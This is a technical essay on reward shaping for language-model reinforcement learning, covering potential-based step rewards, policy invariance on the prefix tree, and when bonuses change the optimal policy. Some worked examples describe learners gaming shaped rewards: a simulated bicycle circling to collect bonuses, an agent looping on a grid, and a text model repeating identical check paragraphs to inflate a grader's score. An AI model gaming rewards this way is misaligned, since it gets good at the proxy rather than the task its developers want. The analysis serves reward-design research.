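# Step rewards in language generation: why all of them are potential-based, and when they leave the best policy unchanged

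## Writing text as a walk down a tree, and what a potential is

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to a learning task so that the learner gets feedback before the task is over. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries things out, receives a number for how well it did, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned higher numbers. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning to improve mathematics, programming and reasoning, usually with a single reward after the model has written its whole answer. Many researchers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, for single words or single steps of a solution. The risk is that a learner rewarded for steps may become good at the steps and not at the task. A theorem from 1999 identifies one form of extra reward that avoids this risk, the difference between the "potentials" of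 two successive situations. How useful the theorem is for language models depends on how they produce text, which is piece by piece, with only one route to any given text.

### Generation as a decision process

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). The software draws one token, appends it and repeats the process. To apply reinforcement learning, researchers describe this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state follows which (the transition dynamics), a reward for each transition and a discount factor. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the state as the prompt together with all tokens generated so far, and the action as the next token. The next state is the current state with that token appended. The same prefix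 and token always give the same longer prefix, so the only randomness is in the choice of token.

Generation stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or, as *Hista and Numca* (2026) specifies, when the text reaches a maximum length. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) uses this limit to ensure that every generation ends. In that paper, after the last token, the process enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and in which there is no further reward.

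All the texts that could follow a given prompt form a tree. The root is the prompt, the nodes are partial texts (prefixes), and the leaves are finished answers. The structure is a tree because exactly one sequence of choices leads to each prefix, and the prefix records those choices. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, calls this property history-injectivity and contrasts text with a robot arm, which can reach the same joint configuration by many different motions. To compute everything exactly, Siboni also built a small version with four tokens, which has 4,096 leaves for answers of six positions and 65,536 for answers of eight. With a real vocabulary and answers thousands of tokens long, training visits only a tiny fraction of the tree.

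*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, distinguishes actions that are single tokens, longer segments or whole turns of a conversation. If each action is a reasoning step, the nodes are further apart, but the structure is still a tree as long as the text itself determines where each step ends, for example with a line break. Calling outside tools adds randomness, since the results of a search aren't known in advance. Siboni points out that the structure is still a tree, because the returned text is added to the context and so becomes part of the prefix. However, the prefix may no longer be the whole state. Zhang describes such agents as acting in a partially observed environment, and a file system or web page can differ even when the text is identical.

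A policy assigns a probability to every possible next token at every prefix. A language model is such a policy, and its probability of writing a finished answer y is the product of its token probabilities along the path to y. The outcome reward R(y) is the reward for the finished answer. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a verifier assigns a reward of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one, and every token before the last gets a reward of 0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the outcome reward can also come from a model of human preferences, a unit test for code or a fixed rule.

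The return of one generation is the sum of its rewards, each weighted by how late it comes:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ ranges from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, a late reward counts as much as an early one. Han and Hu use this undiscounted version, as does *Hista and Numca*. In a long answer, even γ = 0.99 nearly eliminates late rewards, since a reward that arrives after a thousand steps is multiplied by about 0.00004. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. If γ = 1 and the only reward is the outcome reward, the return is R(y), and the optimal policies are exactly those that write only answers with the highest attainable R(y).

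### One number for thousands of tokens

The task defined this way is complete without step rewards. The argument for adding them is that they can help the model learn. Zhang puts a typical answer to a school-level arithmetic problem at about 500 tokens and one to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to more than 30,000. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, averaged about 23,000 on a well-known American mathematics competition. Agents that browse or write software routinely use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more in one run. Without step rewards, the model receives only one reward, at the end. Some widely used training methods spread that reward evenly, so that every token of a correct answer is reinforced equally and every token of an incorrect one is penalized equally. In Zhang's example, an agent makes one wrong tool call in its third turn, and the dozens of sound actions after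 it receive the same penalty as the mistake.

Before the first success, the learner faces a different problem. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, all failed attempts have the same total reward, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) observes. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish a near miss from nonsense, and the learner has nothing to guide it. Zhang counts 69 papers on this problem between January 2024 and July 2026, of which 56 propose a new way of assigning credit.

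A step reward F is an extra reward for adding a token or a reasoning step. For example, *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) compares the model's reasoning with a reference solution segment by segment. As a successful attempt proceeds, its accumulated reward rises from 0 to 1, while an unsuccessful attempt may stop gaining reward where it leaves the reference. The learner trains on R + F instead of R. An answer's summed bonus, B(y), is the total of all step rewards on the path from the prompt to the finished answer.

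R + F defines a new task, and its best policy may be a bad policy for the original one. In the 1990s, for example, an agent riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for heading towards its goal and learned to ride in circles. Policy invariance means that adding the step reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a shaped task: that its solution also solves the original task, and that it is easier to solve. Policy invariance guarantees only the first, so a policy-invariant step reward can be useless or even hinder learning.

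### The theorem of 1999 and its converse

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the first question its standard answer. A potential Φ is a function that attaches a number to each state. The number can be anything, though it helps to think of it as a rough estimate of how promising the state is. A step reward is potential-based if, for a transition from state s to state s′, it equals

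F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a more promising state adds a bonus, and moving back subtracts the same amount, apart from discounting. The theorem is that if F has this form, R + F and R have the same optimal policies.

The proof takes a few lines, and Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, gives it in full. Let Q\*(s, a) be the optimal action value: the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. Optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything that follows. For transitions without chance, as in text, it reads

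Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. (With chance in the transitions, the right-hand side becomes an average over s′, and the argument is the same.) Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) on the right and take it away again inside the maximum:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max [Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)].

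The first bracket is the shaped reward, R + F. Q\* − Φ appears both on the left and inside the maximum, so it satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. For γ below 1, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q\* − Φ is the optimal action value of the shaped task. Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, subtracting it shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount and leaves the best action unchanged.

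Klassen adds that the same subtraction works for the values of any policy, optimal or not, so potential-based shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. This matters in practice because training seldom reaches an optimum. The ideal potential sets Φ(s) equal to the optimal value of the state. Every state of the shaped task then has optimal value zero, and the immediate reward alone shows whether an action was right. Nobody has this potential at the start, because finding it would mean solving the task. For simple learners that keep a table of action values, Bahrpeyma reports a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora that a learner that receives the shaped reward and starts with a table of zeros makes the same choices as an unshaped learner whose table starts out filled with Φ, provided that both choose by comparing the values within a state. This exact equivalence need not hold for neural networks.

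The undiscounted case, which is usual for language models, needs an extra condition. With γ = 1, the theorem assumes a single absorbing end state that every policy eventually reaches and after which there is no more reward. The formula for F applies to transitions out of all the other states. In the end state, the action values are zero with or without shaping, so the identity "shaped value equals original value minus Φ" can hold there only if Φ is zero there. With one end state, this can always be arranged by adding the same constant to every potential, which leaves their differences unchanged when γ = 1. For tasks that can end in several different states, Bahrpeyma gives a standard sufficient condition, that the potential is zero at every end state, and credits it to later work from 2017 rather than to the original theorem.

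The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state the converse: if F is not potential-based, then there are some transition dynamics and some base reward R for which no optimal policy under R + F is optimal under R. Such an F need not mislead in every task, or in any particular one. Ng and colleagues note in their abstract that the potential-based form is necessary only in the absence of further assumptions about the decision process. The converse is a strong warning to someone who designs a reward before knowing the environment. For text, the dynamics are known in advance, because each step appends a token, and with the dynamics fixed there may be other harmless rewards.

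Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, narrowed this gap for discounted tasks that never end. They assume the designer already knows which transitions are impossible, and ask which step rewards preserve the optimal policies for every base reward and all dynamics consistent with that knowledge. Potential-based rewards are still the only ones that do, provided that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions can lead to them.

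### What the step rewards add up to

Jenner and colleagues also explain where the word "potential" comes from. In physics, the energy needed to move through certain force fields, gravity among them, depends on the starting point and the end point and not on the route between them. Potential-based rewards behave in the same way. On a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the step reward for the transition from s_k to s_{k+1} enters the return with weight γ^k, so it contributes

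γ^k [γΦ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k)] = γ^{k+1}Φ(s_{k+1}) − γ^kΦ(s_k).

The positive part of each contribution is the negative part of the next one. In the sum over all steps they cancel in pairs, like the sections of a collapsing telescope, and only the two outermost terms survive. If G is the original return and G′ the shaped one, then

G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Suppose an answer takes three steps, and the potentials are 0.2 at the prompt, 0.5 after the first step, 0.4 after the second and 0.7 at the finished answer. With γ = 1, the step rewards are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.3. They add up to 0.5, which is 0.7 − 0.2, because the middle potentials, 0.5 and 0.4, cancel out. With γ = 0.9, the step rewards are 0.25, −0.14 and 0.23. Their discounted sum is 0.3103, which is 0.9³ × 0.7 − 0.2, so the middle potentials cancel out again.

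Rafailov and colleagues apply the undiscounted form to language models. They call two token-level rewards equivalent if they differ by Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), and cite the 1999 theorem for the claim that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. By the identity, this difference adds Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the return of a single answer. The term −Φ(s₀) doesn't affect which policy is best, because s₀ is the prompt, which the policy doesn't choose. In a task that runs forever, the discounted final term γ^T Φ(s_T) has no effect either, because it goes to zero when γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Text generation stops after finitely many tokens, so the final term remains, and it depends on the finished answer s_T, which the policy does choose.

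## Why every step reward on the tree is a difference of potentials

How much this final term matters depends on which step rewards are potential-based. Every step reward on the prefix tree is, whereas only a few are in most environments. The proof uses only the fact that each prefix has a single path from the prompt.

### The running sum

Take any step reward F, with γ = 1. For each prefix s, add up the step rewards on the path from the prompt to s and call the total Φ(s). The path from the prompt to itself is empty, so Φ(prompt) = 0. Now let the model append a token to s, which gives the longer prefix s′. The path to s′ is the path to s plus this one step, so

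Φ(s′) = Φ(s) + F(s, a, s′),

and therefore F(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). That is the potential-based form, and the argument put no restriction on F. It could be the score of a careful grader, a payment of 0.01 for every comma, or a table of random numbers drawn up before training.

The construction assumes that the reward for a step depends only on the prefix and the token. A grader that reads the finished answer before scoring the steps can give the same opening different scores in different answers, in which case Φ has no single value for that opening. Each answer still has a summed bonus.

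The potential is unique up to one constant per prompt, which cancels in every step reward. If Φ and Ψ both reproduce F, then Φ − Ψ has the same value before and after every step. Since every prefix lies on a path from the prompt, Φ − Ψ has the same value throughout that prompt's tree.

With Φ(prompt) = 0, the potential of a finished answer y is its summed bonus B(y). The telescoping identity G′ = G + Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) then becomes G′ = R(y) + B(y), which we could also get without potentials by adding up the rewards. Since every step reward for text is potential-based, describing F this way does not distinguish it from any other step reward.

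For example, suppose a model can open its answer with step A or step B, and each opening has two endings. A grader gives a reward of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. After A, it gives 0.1 for the ending A1 and 0.9 for A2; after B, it gives 0.7 for B1 and 0.1 for B2. A1 and B1 are correct and have an outcome reward of 1, while A2 and B2 are wrong and have an outcome reward of 0. The grader's worst mistake is giving its highest score to A2, a wrong ending. The running sums of the grader's rewards are 0.6 at A, 0.2 at B, 0.7 at A1, 1.5 at A2, 0.9 at B1 and 0.3 at B2. The difference between the sums at A2 and A is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, which equals the grader's reward for the step from A to A2.

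Rafailov and colleagues use a definition of equivalent rewards that places no condition on the endings. On the tree, this makes any two token-level rewards equivalent, because their difference is a difference of potentials. A reward of 1 for correct answers would then be equivalent to a reward of 1 for wrong ones, and the two would have the same optimal policies. This conclusion doesn't follow from the 1999 theorem, because its undiscounted version assumes a single end state. Rafailov and colleagues add the missing condition in their main theorem, which requires that the optimal value V\* be zero at every terminal state. Since V\* is the potential in that theorem, the extra rewards add up to −V\*(prompt) for every answer, right or wrong.

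### Slopes that cannot contradict each other

Jenner and colleagues explain the same result geometrically. They treat states as nodes of a graph and possible transitions as arrows between them, then define a version of calculus on the graph. A potential assigns each node a height, and its gradient assigns each arrow the change in height along it, apart from discounting. The return is the sum of the rewards along a path, which is the counterpart of a line integral. A step reward is potential-based if it is the gradient of some potential.

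On most graphs, most sets of step rewards are not differences of any potential. Suppose a robot can cross a grid of four squares by going right and then down, or down and then right. If the first route gives a total reward of 3 and the second gives 5, the potential at the far corner would have to be both 3 and 5 higher than at the start. Jenner and colleagues call such a pair of two-step routes a diamond, and the difference between the two returns its curl. A gradient, meaning a set of rewards that are differences of a potential, has zero curl on every diamond. The curl here is −2, so no potential can produce these rewards.

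In the prefix tree, adding different tokens to the same prefix produces different prefixes, and no later tokens can make them the same again, so only one route leads to each prefix. A reward is path-dependent when two routes to the same state give different totals. No step reward on the tree can be path-dependent, and every step reward is therefore a difference of potentials.

Jenner and colleagues distinguish two properties. A reward is finitely conservative if any two finite paths with the same start, end and length have the same return. It is conservative if any two endless paths from the same start have the same return. Only the second property guarantees that optimal policies stay unchanged. Their example has two one-way roads that start at zero, one through the positive whole numbers and one through the negative. (The rule as printed would let a traveller switch roads, but the surrounding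 text makes clear that the roads are separate.) Because the roads never meet after zero, every reward is finitely conservative and is the gradient of a potential. But a reward that is higher on one road than on the other still changes which road is best.

In their endless, discounted setting, this can fail only if the potential is unbounded. When a text has a length limit, the tree is finite, so the potential is bounded, but the final term stays in the sum.

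Researchers have also generalised potentials to depend on the time step or the action just taken, and Jenner and colleagues derive both versions from their analogy with physics. Neither version adds anything for text, because an ordinary potential on prefixes can already depend on how many tokens the prefix contains and which one came last.

### When the bonus is safe for every outcome reward

Every step reward F on the tree is a difference of potentials, so having that form doesn't determine whether F changes the optimal policies. Adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for every outcome reward R if and only if B(y), the total of F along the answer y, is the same for all finished answers to the prompt.

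One direction is immediate. A policy's expected return in the shaped task is the average of R(y) + B(y), weighted by the policy's probability of writing each answer y. If B(y) = c for every y, the shaped return of every policy is its original return plus c. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, even among bad ones.

For the other direction, suppose that B is not constant, and choose the outcome reward R(y) = −B(y)/2. The shaped total is

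R(y) + B(y) = −B(y)/2 + B(y) = B(y)/2.

An optimal policy writes only answers with the smallest bonus under R alone, and only answers with the largest bonus under R + F. Since these bonuses differ, no policy is optimal in both tasks. Adding F also reverses the ranking of any two answers with different bonuses. For the four endings, the order from best to worst is B2, A1, B1, A2 under R and A2, B1, A1, B2 under R + F.

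The same reversal occurs with positive outcome rewards, since R(y) = 1 − B(y)/2 gives the four endings outcome rewards between 0.25 and 0.85. The theorem also holds without an R designed to oppose the bonus. Suppose the only permitted outcome rewards are 0 and 1, and two answers with different bonuses both count as correct. They tie for best without the bonus, but adding it means the one with the smaller B is no longer optimal. The set of optimal policies therefore changes, although less dramatically.

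Jenner and colleagues prove the counterpart for their endless, discounted tasks, using an even simpler test case, R = 0. With no base reward, every policy is optimal. If F preserves this, every policy must also be optimal under F alone, so F must give all of them the same expected return. They also show that a reward that always preserves the optimal policies preserves the whole ranking of policies by expected return. They note that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a result similar to one of their steps, that a reward with the same return on all endless paths from a given start must be a potential difference.

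In the test case R = −B/2, the step rewards reverse the ranking rather than only breaking ties. This case also settles a question that the converse of the 1999 theorem leaves open for text, where the dynamics are fixed. Even with fixed dynamics, any step reward with unequal totals changes the best policy for some outcome reward R.

Equal totals are a strict condition. In the example, the six step rewards must satisfy three equations for the four bonuses to be equal. In Siboni's miniature version with four tokens, if every answer fills all six positions, there are 5,460 step rewards and 4,095 equations. The designer can still choose a potential for each unfinished prefix and one common value for all the endings. An ordinary grader is very unlikely to meet this condition by chance, so the designer has to build it in.

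### When the outcome reward is known

A designer usually has one particular outcome reward in mind, and then the bonuses may differ to some extent. Skalse and colleagues study this question for general environments, where they characterise every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. For text the condition is short. Let y\* be a best answer under R. The optimal policies stay the same if and only if all the best answers have equal bonuses and every other answer y satisfies

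B(y) − B(y\*) < R(y\*) − R(y).

An answer may be ahead in bonus as long as its lead is smaller than its deficit in outcome reward.

If the outcome reward is 0 or 1 and at least one correct answer is reachable, the optimal set stays the same exactly when all correct answers have the same bonus and no wrong answer's bonus exceeds theirs by 1 or more. The wrong answers may have different bonuses. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, they all have outcome reward 0, so any difference in bonus changes the optimal set, though no policy could have answered correctly anyway.

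Designers often multiply the step rewards by a weight w before adding them. The totals for the four endings at two weights are as follows.

| Ending | Outcome reward | First step | Last step | Summed bonus | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (correct) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| A2 (wrong) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| B1 (correct) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
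| B2 (wrong) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Without the bonuses, A1 and B1 are equally good, and any policy that writes only these two is optimal. At weight 1, only B1 remains optimal. Policy invariance fails because the optimal set has shrunk, although B1 is still a correct answer. The wrong answer A2 scores higher than B1 when 1.5w exceeds 1 + 0.9w, which means w is above 1/0.6, or about 1.67. At weight 2, the best policy always writes A2.

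The weaker outcome at weight 1 would be acceptable for many purposes. Someone who wants correct answers and doesn't care which ones can drop the requirement that those answers have equal bonuses. The highest bonus of any wrong answer then only has to be less than 1 plus the highest bonus of any correct one. A small enough weight always achieves this on a finite tree. However, no positive weight restores the tie between A1 and B1, because 0.7w and 0.9w are equal only when w is 0.

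Bonuses can also change the best ending within a branch without changing the best answer overall. Between weights 1.25 and 1.67, B1 still has the highest total, but a model that has already written A gets a higher total from the wrong A2 than from the correct A1. Bonuses affect early training too. An untrained model that picks its endings at random averages 0.5 in outcome reward whether it opens with A or B. With bonuses at weight 1, it averages 1.6 after A and 1.1 after B, so the first updates push it towards A even though the answer with the highest total begins with B.

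### A bonus that repeats the outcome reward

Some bonuses with very unequal totals are harmless because they rank the answers as R does. If B(y) = aR(y) + c with a positive a, the shaped total is (1 + a)R(y) + c, and the order of the answers is the same as before. (Any a above −1 would do. The reversal in the proof corresponds to a = −2.)

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) propose a method of this kind in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They start from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to give a finished answer a single score. When the network computes this score, its last layer assigns each token an attention weight, which indicates how much the token contributes to the result. They average these weights over the layer's parallel parts and rescale them so that the weights of the generated tokens add up to 1. Each token's reward is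 its weight times the final score, and the usual score is still added at the end. They report faster and more stable training in three settings, including multi-turn conversation.

To prove that the optimal policy is unchanged, they set Φ(s) to the final score times the sum of the attention weights so far, observe that each step reward is a difference of this Φ, and cite the 1999 theorem. But the undiscounted form of the theorem doesn't cover this case, because the weights add up to 1 at a finished answer, which makes the terminal potential the answer's whole score, and that differs from answer to answer. The conclusion is still right because the step rewards add up to R(y), so the shaped total is 2R(y).

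A variant in the same paper shows how the two arguments differ. To keep the total reward from growing, Chan and colleagues mix the per-token rewards with the original reward. At one extreme of the mixture, they give all the reward along the way and nothing extra at the end. They exclude this extreme from their theoretical claim and report only that it works well in practice. If the potential-based form were enough to preserve the optimum, the step rewards could be removed without changing it. But then no reward would be left, and every policy would have to be optimal. Comparing totals shows that the optimum is still the original one at this extreme, because each answer y still receives a total reward of R(y).

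The caveat about graders that read the finished answer first also applies to this method. The final score and the attention weights both depend on how the text ends, so when the model samples its tokens at random, the same prefix can receive different bonuses in different answers. Φ is then not strictly a function of the prefix, but the bonuses still sum to R(y).

### Training that stays close to a reference model

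The weaker conditions assume that the learner only maximizes total reward. Training on human preferences usually also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues recall that the optimal policy then writes y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β), where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of y and β sets the strength of the penalty. This policy spreads its probability over all answers the reference model could write, not only the best, but shifts it toward the better ones.

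Adding a step reward multiplies each answer's share by exp(B(y)/β) before the shares are rescaled to add up to 1. The shares stay the same only if this factor is the same for every answer that the reference model could write. So with such a penalty, the bonuses must be equal even for a single known R, and even small differences change the policy. A bonus proportional to R now also changes the policy, concentrating it more strongly on high scores, as a smaller β would.

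The size of the effect depends on β. Suppose that the reference model assigns the four endings equal probability and that β = 0.1. Without bonuses, the optimal policy writes A1 and B1 almost exactly half the time each, and the wrong answer A2 about twice in 100,000 answers. With the bonuses at weight 1, it writes B1 87% of the time, A1 12% and A2 1.6%. In the task without the penalty, a correct answer still scored highest with these bonuses, but with the penalty they make A2 about 700 times as frequent.

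### Taking the potential back at the end

If the designer wants to keep the grader's scores for A and B without changing the best policy, the last step has to make the step rewards add up to the same total for every finished answer. The step into A adds 0.6 and the step out of A subtracts it, but no later step subtracts the potential of a finished answer.

We can therefore set the potential of all four endings to zero and keep Φ(A) = 0.6 and Φ(B) = 0.2. The first-step rewards are still 0.6 and 0.2. The last-step reward is now 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 after A and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 after B, whichever ending the model chooses. All four bonuses are then zero, so A1 and B1 are tied at 1 again and the original optimum is restored at any weight.

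However, this discards the grader's scores for the endings. A1 and A2 both receive a step reward of −0.6 at the last step, so the mistaken 0.9 for A2 no longer has any effect, but neither does the well-deserved 0.7 for B1. The potential now scores only unfinished text, leaving finished text to the outcome reward.

Zero is a convenient terminal potential, but not the only one. With γ = 1, any value shared by all endings of a prompt has the same effect, because the constant cancels in every comparison. If that value were 0.5, the last step's reward would be −0.1 after A and 0.3 after B, and every bonus would be 0.5. The published condition is nevertheless zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* calls this the only requirement on the potential in tasks with finite episodes, and adds that when it is met, invariance doesn't depend on whether the potential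 is accurate. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the condition from the link between shaping and a learner's starting values. The action value of a terminal state is zero, so its starting value Φ must be zero too. With discounting and answers of different lengths, zero has an advantage over other constants.

### Distinct endings or one shared end state

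Two statements about text generation are both correct, although they seem to contradict each other. The first is that every step reward is potential-based, so being potential-based does not guarantee that the optimum stays the same. The second is that potential-based step rewards never change the optimum. The statements differ only in what they assume happens after the last token.

In the prefix tree each finished answer is a state of its own, with its own potential. Now add one more step, which pays nothing, from every finished answer to a single end state. The graph is no longer a tree, because the end state has as many routes leading to it as there are answers. For F to be potential-based on this larger graph, the added steps must have the right form too:

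0 = Φ(end) − Φ(y) for every finished answer y.

All finished answers must therefore have the same potential, and since Φ(y) is B(y) plus a constant, they must have the same summed bonus. Conversely, if every finished answer has summed bonus c, setting Φ to the running sum and Φ(end) to c satisfies all the equations. With one shared end state, F is therefore potential-based exactly when all finished answers have the same summed bonus. The result is the same if the last token leads straight to the end state, since the step rewards on every route must then add up to Φ(end) − Φ(prompt).

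A step reward is potential-based only if all routes between the same two states have the same total reward. Adding a shared end state after the four endings makes the routes from A through A1 and A2 meet, which creates a diamond. The rewards total 0.1 on the first route and 0.9 on the second, so the curl is −0.8 and no potential fits. After the repair, both routes total −0.6 and the curl is zero. The shared end state turns a difference between answers into a difference between routes, which the potential-based form does not allow.

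Papers on language models use both conventions, and some leave the choice open. The absorbing state that Han and Hu place after the last token reads most naturally as one shared state. Such a state no longer contains the answer, so the outcome reward has to come with the step into it, which is where they put it. Rafailov and colleagues, who describe the process as tree-structured, keep the endings distinct and set the value to zero at each. Chan and colleagues allow for "a separate (set of) absorbing state(s)" in their general definition, but in their language model the absorbing states are the completed texts, so the endings are again distinct and have different potentials. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) also gives different endings different potentials.

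Skalse and colleagues define a potential function to be zero at every terminal state, so the running sum in the example would not count as one. Their terminal states are loops that the process never leaves and that give zero reward. They assume γ is below 1, so shaping would add (γ − 1)Φ to each round of such a loop, which is zero only if Φ is zero. With γ = 1, as in undiscounted text, the added amount is zero for any Φ. Loops at separate endings then do not constrain the terminal potentials, so the condition on them has to come from the definition.

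*TACO* (2026), which trains language-model agents that use tools, shows why it is useful to check which version a proof relies on. Its process reward is the difference in potential between two moments in a run, one before and one after a tool branch. The potential at each moment is whether a trial answer taken there is correct. The paper's invariance result assumes a terminal potential of zero, in which case the return shifts by −Φ(s₀) for every policy. A single difference between two intermediate states meets this assumption only if the remaining steps supply the other differences, down to zero at the end; otherwise its total varies from answer to answer. In practice, *TACO* applies the reward to whole runs and normalises it within groups, so it presents the result as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

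## When different routes lead to the same state

Every step reward for text has the potential-based form, so checking for that form can't reveal a mistake. The check is useful for finding mistakes in environments where an agent can return to an earlier state, because most step rewards there lack the form.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting rewards while heading towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of reward shaping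 to rewards that are not potential-based.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move between neighbouring positions has a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal has a reward of 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move between positions. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so going forward and back again earns 1. Going straight from the first position to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106, but each detour forward and back adds 1, so the agent can always earn more by delaying its arrival.

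No potential can produce this bonus. If an agent starts at s and returns to s, the undiscounted potential differences add up to Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, whereas the designer's bonuses add up to 3. Klassen repairs this by assigning the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal. Forward moves still earn the extra 3, but backward moves now lose 3. A detour again lowers the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added the bonus, and every route from the first position to the goal gains the same 9. With discounting, the bonuses around a single loop can have a nonzero sum, but if the potential is bounded, the discounted bonuses on any infinite path from s add up to −Φ(s), whether or not the path contains loops.

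The repair depends on treating the bicycle's position as the state. If the state instead included a complete record of the ride, no state would ever recur. The original bonus would then be a difference of potentials, with Φ equal to three times the number of forward moves so far, but the agent would still collect more reward by riding back and forth.

A prefix is such a record. If a model writes a paragraph checking its work and then repeats it word for word, it reaches a new state, because the text is now longer. A grader that gives 0.1 for each check would give 2 for twenty identical ones, twice the reward for a correct answer. Where the bicycle rode in a circle, the model moves along a long branch of the tree, and the running-sum potential keeps rising.

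### A warning that depends on the environment

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model to guide a separate agent through simulated rooms with doors and keys. The language model divides the task into subgoals and scores each situation from 0 to 1 by how close it is to the current subgoal. They use this score as a potential and argue that even a badly wrong score cannot change the optimal policy. They contrast this with Text2Reward and Eureka, in which a language model writes code for a dense reward, one that gives feedback at most steps. They warn that such rewards are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

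This warning is useful in the simulated rooms. An agent that receives the score itself at every step can collect it by waiting next to a door, while one that receives only changes in the score gains nothing by waiting, at least without discounting. For a model writing text, the warning can't be used to tell safe rewards from unsafe ones, because even a badly coded dense reward is a difference of potentials.

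The formula that Hounwanou and colleagues use also lets an agent collect reward by going in loops, because it doesn't account for changes of subgoal. For a move from s to s′ with current subgoal g, they add γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), even if the subgoal changes after the move. Suppose γ = 1 and the agent reaches a door, which raises the score for "reach the door" from 0 to 1. The subgoal then becomes "fetch the key", for which the door scores 0. No step reward subtracts this drop. If the planner later returns to "reach the door" while the agent is standing where the key was, the agent can earn the door's bonus again. Each round trip between the two places earns 2. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would prevent this. Their numerical check doesn't test for this problem because it uses only three states, each with a fixed potential.

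### Turning any reward into a potential

Experts often find it easier to recommend actions than to score states. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) wanted to let experts specify any reward while keeping the guarantee of the 1999 theorem. They illustrate the difficulty with potentials for state-action pairs. If an expert assigns 1 to a recommended pair and 0 to all others, the potential drops from 1 to 0 when the agent takes the recommended action. The step reward is therefore −1, which discourages that action.

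Their solution is to learn the potential. While the main learner estimates action values for the task, a second learner estimates action values Φ for the expert's reward with its sign reversed. Call the expert's reward E(s, a). By the Bellman equation for the current policy, the second learner's values satisfy, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −E(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the next action. Rearranging gives

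γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = E(s, a).

Once Φ has converged, its differences reproduce the expert's reward on average. Φ changes during learning, so the method subtracts the older value for the current state-action pair from the discounted newer value for the next one. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that these differences cancel, leaving only the initial potential Φ₀(s, a), so starting Φ at zero preserves the optimal policy.

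They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a bonus for every move right or down. When they added the bonus directly to the reward, the agent found a loop that let it keep collecting the bonus, and it got worse at reaching the goal over 100 episodes. When they used the learned potential instead, the agent learned faster than one given no bonus.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the error in the proof in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. For a decision at time t, the later differences sum to −Φ_t(s, a), the negative of the current potential rather than the initial one. These are the same only at the agent's first decision. In the 1999 theorem, the sum is −Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Here it depends on the action and can change which one is best. If two actions are worth 0.3 and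 0.2 in the original task and their current potentials are 0 and −0.5, their shaped values are 0.3 and 0.7.

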